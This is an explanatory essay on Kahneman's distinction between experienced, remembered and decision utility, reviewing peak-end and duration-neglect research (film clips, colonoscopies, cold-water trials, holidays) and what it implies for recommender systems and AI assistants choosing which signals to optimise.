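# Experienced, Remembered and Decision Utility: Which Should a System Serving a Person Track?

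## What are experienced, remembered and decision utility?

Experienced utility, remembered utility and decision utility are three measures of how good or bad something is for a person. Experienced utility is how good or bad it feels while the person lives through it, remembered utility is how they judge it afterwards, and decision utility is how much weight they give it when they choose. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew the distinction with several colleagues during the 1990s, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin formalised it in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). The distinction matters for any software meant to serve people, because its builders need some measure of whether it is doing its job.

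Someone opens a short-video app at nine, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at half past eleven. They could stop at any time, but they keep watching. The videos are pleasant at first, with a couple of real laughs, and then mostly flat. Brushing their teeth later that night, they think of the evening as wasted. All of this can be true together, and a company that wanted to do well by this person would act differently depending on whether it went by what they did, how they felt at the time, or how they judged the evening afterwards. Conversely, a person may come close to giving up on a slow, upsetting film, feel bad through most of it, and be glad for years that they saw it.

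### From pleasure to choice

"Utility" was originally a word about pleasure and pain. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham placed mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which in his view determine both what people do and what they ought to do. He defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which he said mean the same thing in this context. If he was right, the questions about the evening of videos hardly need separating. He held that something is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of their pleasures or reduces the sum of their pains. Because pleasure and pain also move people to act, their choices should lead them towards their own good, except when they misjudge the consequences.

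In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would measure pleasure so that it could be summed. His "hedonimeter" would register the height of one person's pleasure from moment to moment, its index sometimes "flickering with the flutter of the passions" and sometimes staying near zero for hours. In a passage that Kahneman and colleagues quote, the machine traces a curve on a moving surface, and the quantity of happiness between two dates is the area between the curve and the zero line. Edgeworth was serious about this idea. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that he believed utility was directly measurable and put his hopes in new work in "physio-psychology".

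Nobody built the instrument for measuring pleasure, and its absence became an argument for doing without pleasure as a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) dates this change to criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that economists had no accurate way to measure pleasure on a cardinal scale, where the size of a difference means something, and should therefore keep to ordinal comparisons, which show only that a person ranks one thing above another. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and sought to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought numbers back to represent a person's preferences. They assigned higher numbers to the options a person preferred and made no claim about how anything felt.

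In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, an approach economists came to call revealed preference. On this theory, a shopper who takes tea when coffee is on offer at the same price has revealed a preference for tea, whether or not they enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most economists did not go so far as to stop believing in minds. Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that the young Samuelson did not hold that extreme view either, and had settled on an ordinal theory of utility by about the middle of 1938. But economists kept the habit of inferring utility from choices.

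Kahneman and colleagues find two standard arguments behind the change. One is that pleasure and pain are private, so nobody can observe or measure them. The other is that nobody needs to measure them, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose whatever provides them, and their choices therefore contain all the information needed.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. If nobody can measure experience, then nobody can check whether choices follow it, and "people maximise their utility" becomes an assumption that economists never test. Kahneman and colleagues consider this perhaps the most serious drawback of dropping the older sense of utility. They answer the claim that feelings can't be measured by pointing to psychophysics, the study of how felt intensity depends on physical magnitude. The loudness of a noise is as private as a pain, yet psychologists have measured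 it for decades, and the relation between felt and physical intensity has a similar shape from one person to the next. This makes measurement plausible for sounds, sugar solutions and electric shocks, but it gives weaker support for measuring the mixed feelings of an evening at home.

### Five terms in place of one

Most things worth evaluating last longer than an instant. The examples in the 1997 paper are a single medical procedure and a safari in Kenya along with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The paper uses five terms to describe such episodes.

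| Term | What it is | How to find it out | In the evening of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How good or bad a single moment feels to the person living it | A report on the spot, or a physiological sign | The laugh at one clip, the dullness at eleven o'clock |
| Total utility | The sum over time of instant utility during an episode | Calculation from the record of moments, by a stated rule | All 150 minutes, added up |
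| Remembered utility | The person's overall judgement of a past episode | A question afterwards | "A wasted evening" |
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices | Observation of what they choose, or of what they would pay | Another clip, and another |
| Predicted utility | How good or bad a person expects an experience to be | A question beforehand | "Ten minutes of this will cheer me up" |

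Total utility differs in kind from the rest. Nobody feels or reports it. It is calculated by adding up moments of experience according to rules that somebody has to choose. Kahneman and colleagues call it a normative concept for that reason, and they defend their own rules with a set of axioms.

In the 1997 paper, remembered utility comes from people's retrospective reports of how much pleasure or displeasure an episode contained. "Were you glad afterwards?" is a broader question. Our viewer might recall the evening as fairly pleasant and still regret it because of the sleep or the book they gave up for it. The survey questions "Did you enjoy it?" and "Was it worth your time?" both collect judgements made after the fact, but the same person can answer them differently on the same night.

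The terms form a rough chain. People live through something, remember it, form expectations from the memory, and choose partly on those expectations. Information can be lost at each step. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people can learn from their own experience to maximise only the utility they remember. If the memory is inaccurate, the next choice will be flawed too, even if the person reasons perfectly well from it.

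The term "experienced utility" causes a good deal of confusion because its meaning has narrowed. The 1997 paper classes remembered utility as a form of experienced utility, since people can report pleasure and pain either in real time or in retrospect, and neither report is inferred from choice. Later writing usually contrasts remembered utility with experienced utility. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis build experienced utility out of moments alone (they write "moment utility" for instant utility) and treat retrospective evaluations as separate and fallible. From here on, "experienced utility" has this narrower sense, which is more convenient for comparing how an evening felt with how the person judged it the next day.

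Kahneman and Riis also describe the distinction as one between the *experiencing self* and the *remembering self*, the labels by which most people now know it. The experiencing self lives in a psychological present of up to about three seconds. They estimate that a waking day contains about 20,000 of these moments and a seventy-year life more than 500 million, nearly all of which leave no lasting memory. The remembering self evaluates the past, and answers when a friend asks how the holiday was. Kahneman's (2010) talk, *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, brought the labels to a much wider audience and has had more than seven million views. The two selves are a figure of speech for two perspectives that one person can take on the same life.

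To show how the perspectives can differ, Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens raptly to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end. The scratch makes a shocking noise, and people commonly say that such an incident ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis disagree, because the noise ruined only the memory and could not undo the half hour of pleasure. They are right about the half hour, but experience and memory are less separate than the example suggests. Memories bring pleasure and distress of their own, as the 1997 paper acknowledges by counting the slide shows as part of the safari. If the listener winces at the thought of that symphony for a month, a full record of their experience would include those bad moments.

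Both perspectives on an episode differ from *life evaluation*, a person's judgement of their life as a whole. Surveys collect it with questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?", and Kahneman and Riis consider the answers even more remote from actual experience. They still want researchers to measure experience and evaluation separately and keep both, because people care a great deal about the story of their lives.

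### The patient with two toasters

The 1997 paper uses a thought experiment, suggested by the economist Paul Romer, against the argument that choices already contain all the information. A patient with unusually severe amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, and his gasp and how quickly he pulls back his hand make it clear that the shock hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he expects nothing bad from either toaster and is indifferent between them.

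His decision utility and predicted utility are the same for both toasters, but his experience of them is very different. If he picks at random, over thirty breakfasts he will get about fifteen shocks that he could have avoided without giving anything up. An economist who recorded only his choices would see an even split and conclude that the toasters were equally good for him. Asking him at supper would not help, because he would have forgotten the shock by then. Someone would have to see him flinch when it happened.

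The patient is consistent and makes no error of reasoning, but he lacks the link that normally carries an experience into the next choice. Most people have that link, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that it is less accurate than economists assume, because memory gives heavy weight to an episode's most intense moment and its final moment (the peak-end rule) and very little to its length.

The toaster example shows that decision utility and experienced utility are different things, because we can coherently describe a case in which they diverge. It cannot show how often they diverge for people with ordinary memories, which is disputed. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, credits James March with suggesting in 1978 that the two typically differ for ordinary decision makers. Mitrouchev finds the distinction intuitively appealing, but argues that significant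 evidence for such a gap is still lacking and that economists may return to decision utility as their standard of welfare.

### What a system can find out

A recommender system is software that chooses a few videos, songs, articles or other items to show a particular person, out of far more than anyone could look through. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out whole tasks. Both can record huge numbers of choices with almost no effort. A video app can log what a person opens, how long they stay, what they skip and whether they return the next day. An assistant's developer can log which of two drafts a user keeps, or whether the user asks the same thing again. Both can also ask for ratings, such as a thumb up or down after an answer, or a survey question a day later. Reports of how people feel during an experience are harder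 to collect, because asking interrupts the experience.

These signals correspond only loosely to the three measures. Choices bear on decision utility, but a clip that plays on while the viewer looks out of the window also appears in the log as a choice. A rating comes close to remembered utility if the user gives it after the episode is over, while a rating given halfway through a clip is closer to a report of how the user feels at that moment. On many evenings all the signals would agree and it would hardly matter which the system used, but on the evening described above they disagree. Judged by viewing time, the evening was a great success and the app should offer more of the same. The viewer's verdict at bedtime was that it was a failure, and going by their feelings along the way, the app would have done best to let them go at around half past nine. A designer who tunes a system to raise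 one of these numbers has in effect decided which one to trust, even if nobody at the company discussed it. A designer who combines them makes the same kind of decision by choosing how much weight to give each.

The designer would still have to make that decision with better instruments, because even a working hedonimeter would measure only how the evening felt, not how much the feeling should count. Kahneman and colleagues adopt Bentham's hedonic reading of utility without endorsing his view that pleasure and pain govern human action. They confine their analysis to situations where someone has first made "a separate value judgment" that experience is a proper standard for comparing the outcomes. They write that such situations exist but do not cover all human outcomes. If two ways of doing a painful medical procedure are equally safe and informative, for example, hardly anyone would deny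 that the less painful one is better for the patient. An evening of videos that someone opened to relax is probably a similar case. A phone call to a dying friend is very different, because a record of how each minute felt would leave out most of the reason for making the call.

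## How does the memory of an experience differ from the experience?

According to the peak-end rule, the most intense moment of an experience and its last one dominate the memory of it. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect of its own on how people judge it afterwards. Together, these findings are the main evidence that remembered utility differs from total utility.

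The extent to which people's memory of an experience differs from the experience itself is less clear now than it seemed in the 1990s. Later researchers have mostly confirmed that people disregard how long an experience lasted when they look back on it, but they have found weaker support for the idea that the peak and the end count for more than the rest.

### Two procedures, scored two ways

Suppose two patients go through a painful procedure and rate their pain once a minute, from 0 for none to 10 for the worst they can imagine. The first patient's procedure takes four minutes and stops just when the pain is at its height. The second patient goes through the same four minutes and then another six, in which the pain gradually fades. (The numbers are invented.)

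| | Short procedure | Long procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, minute by minute | 2, 5, 7, 8 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 |
| Sum of all minutes | 22 | 44 |
| Peak | 8 | 8 |
| End | 8 | 2 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 5 |
| Plain average of all minutes | 5.5 | 4.4 |

Total utility is the sum of the minute-by-minute pain ratings, and by that measure the long procedure is twice as bad. The peak-end rule averages only the worst rating and the last one. That gives 8 for the short procedure (8 and 8) and 5 for the long one (8 and 2), so the rule predicts that the second patient will have the milder memory. Length doesn't enter the calculation. If the pain stayed at 2 for another hour, the sum would rise by 120 and the peak-end average would still be 5.

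The long procedure is the short one plus six more minutes of pain. Preferring the long one therefore violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful period to an episode cannot make it better. Someone who judges an episode by its peak and final pain will violate this principle whenever the added period lowers the final pain rating without raising the peak.

People do make judgements of this kind, at least about others. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which Kahneman and Carol Varey showed people lists of discomfort ratings that somebody had supposedly given every five minutes during an experience such as listening to a loud drill. The readers reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it added five minutes of discomfort. Across all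 the lists, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration accounted for only another 3%. However, the readers were judging rows of numbers, not discomfort they had felt themselves.

### Penguins, amputations and a slider

To test the idea on people's own experiences, Fredrickson and Kahneman needed to know how each person felt during an experience and how they judged it afterwards. They showed 32 students sixteen short film clips. Four ran at the same length for everyone, so the results come from the other twelve. Six of these were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a puppy playing with a flower, and six were unpleasant, including a medical film of an amputation. Each had a long version, lasting between one and about two minutes, and a short version made from roughly the first third. Each student saw only one version of each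 clip. The clips had no plot, and their content appeared in the first few seconds and then hardly changed, so the long version mostly added more time with the same material.

While watching each clip, the students moved a sliding knob that controlled a row of fifteen coloured lights, from red for negative feelings through yellow for neutral to green for positive ones. A computer recorded the knob's position every second, which gave a running measure of instant utility. As soon as the clip ended, the students marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared this overall rating with the most extreme knob reading and the average reading over the last ten seconds.

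The peak and end together correlated with the verdicts at .78 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (Kahneman and colleagues, summarising the experiment in 1997, give .77 for the pleasant clips.) Duration correlated with the verdicts at only .13 for pleasant clips and .25 for unpleasant ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman then controlled for peak and end to test whether a longer clip got a different verdict from a shorter one that had felt the same at those two points. The correlations with duration fell to .06 and −.02.

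This last step matters most for the unpleasant clips, because they became harder to bear as they went on. For all six, the average slider reading was worse at the end of the long version than at the end of the short one. Students judged the longer versions more harshly because of how bad the clips had come to feel, and the extra length itself had no further effect.

Two of the pleasant clips violated temporal monotonicity. Students who watched the puppy clip for 100 seconds reported slightly less overall pleasure than those who watched it for 33, and the same happened with a film of waves breaking on a beach. The average slider reading stayed positive throughout the waves and almost to the end of the puppy clip, so the extra minute lowered the overall rating even though it was mostly pleasant. Each of these averages comes from just sixteen people, so neither result is strong evidence alone.

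The experiment is better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. With the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted verdicts better (.76) than the peak and end combined, and the ending added almost nothing once the peak was known. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average reading over each clip but set it aside because it "offered no new information". That is to be expected, because the films were chosen for their steadiness. When a feeling hardly changes, its peak, end and average are nearly the same, so it is very hard to find out which of them people use.

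### Patients in a Toronto hospital

Medical procedures vary much more than film clips do. Donald Redelmeier, a physician, and Kahneman studied patients in Toronto who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible viewing instrument. As Fredrickson and Kahneman report, 101 patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Afterwards they rated the "total amount of pain experienced" on a ten-point scale. They also ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe or an average visit to the dentist, and said whether they would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema, an X-ray examination of the bowel.

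Kahneman and colleagues report that patients' later ratings of their overall pain had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with the procedure's duration. The typical procedure took 23 minutes, but lengths varied widely, so the weak correlation with duration can't be explained by procedures all being about the same length. The 1997 paper prints the pain records of two of the patients. Most people who look at them think Patient B had the worse experience, but Patient A, whose pain was much higher at the end, gave the worse rating.

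The correlation of .67 is unlikely to reflect only how people use numbers. A patient who rates everything high would give similar ratings during and after the procedure, whatever the patient remembered. But for another 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated the discomfort each minute, and the patients rated nothing until the procedure was over. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates still correlated at .71 with the patients' later ratings. This also makes it unlikely that rating the pain every minute had created the pattern.

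The doctors neglected duration as well. When the researchers asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers had a correlation of just .05 with the length of the procedure. The doctors had been present throughout and had felt none of the pain, so the neglect can't be peculiar to people who have just been hurt.

The study doesn't establish whether the peak and the end affect memory more than the rest of the procedure. A patient with a terrible peak probably had a bad time in general, and nobody had deliberately varied how the procedures ended. Researchers have to change the ending to learn its effect, as they did in the randomised trial reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003).

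### Why length drops out

Kahneman and colleagues explain these results by a *representative moment*, a single impression of an episode that a person forms when looking back. They propose that the person reacts emotionally to this impression and reports that reaction as a judgement of the whole episode. The impression is more a composite than an exact memory of one instant, and it includes both the worst moment and the final one. Fredrickson and Kahneman quote the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that memory "does not make films, it makes photographs", and a photograph of someone in pain does not show how long the pain lasted.

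People can know how long something lasted and still leave it out of their judgement. In the film experiment, the students could clearly tell the long clips from the short ones, though they estimated the ratio of their lengths at about two to one when it was about three to one. The colonoscopy patients were also well aware of how long they had been there. People also think duration matters, since they commonly measure the severity of a jail sentence or a hospital stay by its length. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore regard duration neglect as a matter of attention. When asked "How was it?", people recall a moment and how it felt, and nothing in the question prompts them to think about duration.

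If that is right, drawing people's attention to duration should make them neglect it less, and it does. Duration affects judgments more when each person compares several episodes of obviously different lengths than when separate groups each judge a single episode. In some laboratory tasks, showing people a graph of an episode instead of a row of numbers eliminated the neglect. People also consider duration when they judge something familiar, such as a ringing telephone or their commute. Presumably they know how long a commute should take, so they notice when it takes longer.

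Kahneman and colleagues also suggest why memory might work this way. Present pain makes an animal stop what it is doing, while remembered pain helps it avoid the cause in future. They cite experiments from the 1950s in which rats were given repeated electric shocks, and their later fear varied with the strength of the shocks but not their duration. An animal that only has to decide whether to go near something may do well enough by remembering how badly it can hurt. This is a reasonable guess about the origins of such memory, but it doesn't imply that the same kind of memory is good enough for a person deciding how to spend their evenings.

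Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment suggests that some errors of memory may have nothing to do with peaks, endings or length. They showed the same clips to 96 other people, who ranked them at the end of the session by how much each would add to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a longer videotape. Half knew about the ranking beforehand, and the other half had to rank from memory. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was about half as large among those who ranked from memory (.12 against .24), although the difference was of borderline significance. For pleasant clips, this group ranked the puppy and the penguins higher, and the waves and a flight over an African landscape lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that these people had stopped recalling how the films felt and were judging the idea of each one. A puppy with a flower sounds more charming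 than waves on a beach, even though viewers in the first experiment had enjoyed the waves more.

### Peak and end, or simply the average?

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of .581 (95% confidence interval .487 to .661) between the peak-end score and people's retrospective evaluations. That corresponds to about a third of the variation in the evaluations. The peak-end score predicted the evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability of the experience did. The peak-end effect held up across the conditions they examined, and duration had essentially no effect.

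These results clearly support both findings, but Alaybek and colleagues also found that the simple average of the whole experience predicted people's evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

This result matters because the peak-end rule is supposed to describe how people judge an experience, by giving extra weight to two moments and little or none to the others. If the rule were a complete description, a score made from those two moments should predict people's verdicts better than a score that counts every moment equally. A tie has at least two possible explanations. People may really use the peak and the end, which happen to give a fair estimate of the average. Or they may retain some impression of how good the experience was overall, and the peak and the end predict their verdicts only because they resemble that impression.

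The peak and final moments of an experience usually resemble the experience as a whole. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, cite studies of daily life in which people's feelings at the peak correlated with their average feelings at .79 to .84, and their feelings at the end at .60 to .69. Feelings tend to persist, so the final minute of an experience is often much like the ten before it.

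Only a lopsided experience can tell the two accounts apart. Imagine a third patient whose pain stays at 1 for seven minutes and jumps to 8 in the eighth, when the procedure ends. The sum is 15 and the average is 1.9, so by both measures this patient had a much easier time than the one with the short procedure, whose scores were 22 and 5.5. The peak-end average is 8 for both patients. If people follow the peak-end rule strictly, the third patient's memory will be badly wrong. Some experiences do have this shape, such as a good dinner that ends with a quarrel, but when researchers collect experiences of all shapes, the difference between the two scores mostly disappears.

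This makes memory look more reliable than the early experiments did. A person's verdict is a fair guide to how good an experience was on average, and its main omission is how long the experience lasted. This omission doesn't depend on the peak-end rule, because judging by the average would also ignore length. In the table above, the plain average also favours the long procedure (4.4 against 5.5), though the patient suffered twice as much in total. So when people prefer the longer of two painful episodes, as most did after holding a hand in cold water for two different lengths of time, that isn't enough to prove that they judge by peak and end, because anyone who judges by average quality would prefer it too.

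It is often sensible to ignore length when judging an experience. Nobody expects a two-week holiday to be twice as enjoyable as a one-week holiday, and a friend who asks how it was wants to know about its quality. This defence works less well for the colonoscopy patients, who were rating the total amount of pain and still gave no weight to time. It also fails when the concern is how much time something took. The person who watched videos until half past eleven might have given the clips the same enjoyment rating after 30 minutes as after 150, so a company that collected only those ratings would not learn that its videos had taken up the whole evening. The viewer's complaint about "a wasted evening" came from thinking about the time spent.

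### Do endings count because they come last?

The effect of the ending is the more doubtful half of the peak-end rule. Endings had no detectable effect on how people later judged unpleasant film clips, and where endings do matter, it may not be because they come last.

In her doctoral research, summarised in her 1993 paper with Kahneman, Fredrickson had people talk with a new acquaintance for three half-hour sessions. Some believed the acquaintance would end after the last session, and others expected to meet again another day. For those who thought it was over, feelings during the last conversation corresponded closely to their opinion of the relationship as a whole. There was no such correspondence for those who expected to meet again. The last conversation was equally recent for both groups, so recency can't explain why it mattered only to people who saw it as an ending.

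An ending can also show how things turned out. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman measured people's feelings while they waited in simulated queues. Those who joined an unusually short queue felt good for quite a while, even if it moved slowly, because they hoped to be through soon. When they gave up that hope, their mood dropped sharply. Their overall evaluations reflected the disappointment and none of the pleasant anticipation.

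Sometimes the last moments are easier to remember. People who ate a small portion of potato chips remembered the last bite better than the first, and their enjoyment of the last bite better predicted how much they recalled enjoying the snack. But when experimenters showed them the rating they had given the first bite, they relied on that rating as much as on the last bite. Other experimenters have reproduced the usual end effects and traced them to similar processes, concluding that people don't give endings extra weight merely for being endings. The effect would then depend on whether the last moment is especially memorable or changes the meaning of what came before, which would explain why it is strong in some studies and missing from others.

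### Sweets, holidays and whole days

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested episodes that lasted seconds or minutes and felt much the same throughout, and they warned against extending the results to days or months. They wondered, for example, whether prisoners who gradually adapt to prison would remember a long sentence as less bad than a short one.

Some of the later failures come from the opposite extreme, extremely brief experiences. In 2008 Amy Do, Alexander Rupert and George Wolford reported that children at Halloween were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone.

 

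Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, thought the original experiments had too few participants to be trusted, and tested the idea again in three experiments with 988 people aged from 2 to 97. In the first, people received a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both in either order, and rated how they felt about it on a seven-point scale. A lollipop alone scored 4.53 on average and a Mars bar alone scored 5.72, so people liked the lollipop less. But adding a lollipop after the Mars bar did not lower the rating, which was 5.76. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the data favoured the absence of a peak-end effect by twelve to one.

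This is a convincing failure to replicate, though for a rather marginal case. The participants gave their ratings as soon as they received the sweets, without eating them, so the ratings depended little on memory. People with two sweets were also no happier than people with one, which looks more like indifference to quantity than like adding up the value of each sweet.

The peak-end rule again does poorly with longer and more varied experiences. Mah and Bernstein cite earlier work that found little or no peak-end effect in memories of holidays or pleasant meals. For holidays, happiness during the most memorable or unusual day predicts remembered happiness better than happiness at the best or last moment, and the length of the holiday makes hardly any difference. In *Evaluating multiepisode events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009), which used samples of more than 800 people each from the United States,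 France and Denmark, evaluations of whole days did not appear to follow the rule. A day includes breakfast, a meeting, a phone call and much else, so no single moment can easily represent it. The last moment is usually spent getting ready for bed and is a poor guide to how the day went.

In the largest recent test, Scharbert and colleagues surveyed 1,889 people in four German and Polish samples four or five times a day over four weeks of ordinary life, collecting 131,575 reports of how happy they felt. At the end, they asked everyone how far they agreed with the statement "In general, I feel happy". A person's average over the four weeks explained 45.7% of the variation in the answers. Adding their happiest report and their last one raised this to 48.1%, a small but real improvement.

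The wording of the question mattered. Some participants also judged how happy they had been over the past four weeks, and the last report slightly influenced their judgements, while the happiest had no influence. Others estimated the average of the answers they had given during the study, and neither the happiest report nor the last detectably affected their estimates. Peaks and endings that spanned more than a single report had more influence. In judgements of the past four weeks, the final week carried about half as much weight as the average of the whole period, in addition to its share of that average. Scharbert and colleagues tested eighteen peak and end effects on remembered happiness in all, and ten were significant.

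The researchers also found an error that correlations can't detect. If everyone remembered being exactly one point more anxious than they were, memory and experience would correlate perfectly even though every memory was wrong. People remembered being happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation. When asked about the past four weeks, they overestimated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.67 standard deviations among people randomly assigned to estimate their average answer instead.

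## Why do people choose what they do not enjoy most?

People can choose what they enjoy less because they misremember how something felt, mispredict how it will feel, or want it more than they like it. In the first two cases, they are still trying to choose what they will enjoy. But a person with a strong craving may already know that they won't enjoy the thing much, so better information would not help them.

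### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether errors of memory carry over into choices. They had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14°C, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while a hidden pump slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. The water was still unpleasant at the end, but clearly less so for most of them. The order of the trials varied, and nobody told the students that the trials would differ in anything but the hand they used. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

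The students expected a third trial. Before it began, the experimenter told them it would repeat one of the first two and asked which they wanted. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. If they had been trying to minimize their pain, they would all have chosen the short trial, because the long one was identical except for 30 more seconds of discomfort at the end.

For 21 of the students, pain fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues (1997) report that this group's average pain was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If pain peaked at 60 seconds and the short trial also ended at 8.5, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one, so the long trial should leave the milder memory. The second assumption is fairly safe because the average pain of all 32 students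 at 60 seconds was similar in the two trials (8.44 and 8.34).

The long trial caused more total pain. If the pain fell steadily over the last 30 seconds, it averaged 6.45 and added 30 × 6.45, or about 194 points, to the total from the first minute. Judging by average pain would also favour the long trial, but only if the first minute averaged more than 6.45.

The other eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed. For them the two trials had much the same peak and end, and they split six to five in favour of the short one. That fits the peak-end rule but not the idea that people add up their pain, since these eleven had the most to gain from avoiding the extra half-minute. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 new participants (65%) chose the long trial, so rating the pain had not produced the result.

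When the students compared the two trials after choosing, on average they judged the long one less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with. Seventeen knew that it had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it had been shorter. One student, on comparing the lengths, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The students' choices were only weakly related to their beliefs about the lengths (a correlation of .16) but closely followed their impressions of overall discomfort (.80).

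The students might also have preferred the long trial because they wanted to prove that they could take it, enjoyed the warming water, or felt better afterwards. The 1997 paper reports that interviews and observation supported none of these explanations. Every student pulled his hand out as soon as he could, nobody described the last half-minute as pleasant, and relief was stronger after the short trial. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students made a mistake. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked to keep his hand in the water, which seems right, although they did not test it.

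People avoid this mistake when they can see it. In unpublished experiments that the 1997 paper mentions, people who chose between the pain profiles of a hypothetical long trial and a hypothetical short one almost always took the short one. The readers in Kahneman and Varey's experiment, who favoured the longer series of ratings, had judged each series separately. So people accept the principle that less pain is better, but fail to apply it when they have only two separate impressions and can't tell from them that one trial contained the other.

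However, an explanation may not change the preference of someone who has been through both trials. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) cite a later report by Kahneman that participants still preferred the trial they remembered as less painful after researchers had explained the difference. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noise, people preferred to repeat ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66, rather than the ten seconds alone. Their preferences did not change with practice over a series of ten decisions.

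These results raise a problem about consent. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a medical procedure that a doctor could extend by a period of fading pain. Few patients would agree beforehand to more pain for a better memory, but patients who had experienced both versions would generally ask for the longer one again. We normally trust people who have tried both options over people who have only heard them described, yet here the experienced patients are relying on a faulty comparison. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count.

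### Would you take the same holiday again?

Wirtz and colleagues studied a longer and more varied experience than holding a hand in cold water. They followed 41 students through spring-break holidays of 4 to 11 days. About two weeks beforehand, and again a few days before leaving, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the break and how strongly they would feel pleasant and unpleasant emotions. During the holiday, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to answer the same questions about the present moment. The students reported how they remembered the break a few days after it and again four weeks after it. About a week later, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

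Students who had predicted, experienced or remembered a better holiday were more likely to want to repeat it. This relationship was weakest for predictions and strongest for memories. When all three measures were in one statistical model, only memory predicted the wish to go again. Students' experience at the time was closely related to what they remembered, but where the two differed, their wish to go again was in line with their memory. Unreliable measurement of the experience can't explain this, because each student's score was an average of dozens of reports.

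The finding agrees with the cold-water experiment, but it is weaker evidence. The students only said whether they would go again and didn't have to book a trip. Forty-one people is also a small sample for separating three measures that overlap so much, so the model could easily have missed a modest direct effect of experience. Memory also had an advantage over the other measures, because "How was the holiday?" and "Would you go again?" both call for a judgment of the whole trip, and the students answered them within about a week of each other.

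The study also suggests why people might not notice their errors. The students expected, and later remembered, more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they reported during the break. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people leave out the neutral stretches between notable events, both when they look forward and when they look back. Expectations also influenced memories in addition to the effect of the trip itself. Someone who expects a wonderful week and afterwards remembers one has no reason to think that anything went wrong in between. Schwarz and Xu's (2011) central argument in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* is that the consistency between expectation, choice and memory obscures what people could have learned from the experience itself.

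### How well do people predict their feelings?

Even a person with a perfect memory would have to predict how something new will feel and whether they will go on liking something familiar. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) had people predict how their liking for something would change with daily exposure, then gave it to them every day for a week. They used ice cream in a pilot study, plain yogurt in the main study, and short pieces of music in both. People most often predicted that they would come to like the thing less, even in cases where they came to like it more or dislike it less. The changes individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they went through.

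This failure is narrower than it may sound, because tastes were fairly stable over the week. People knew on Monday whether they disliked plain yogurt, but they could not foresee how their taste would change, which matters when deciding whether to persist with something unrewarding at first. According to the 1997 paper, most people also don't know how much familiarity alone increases liking.

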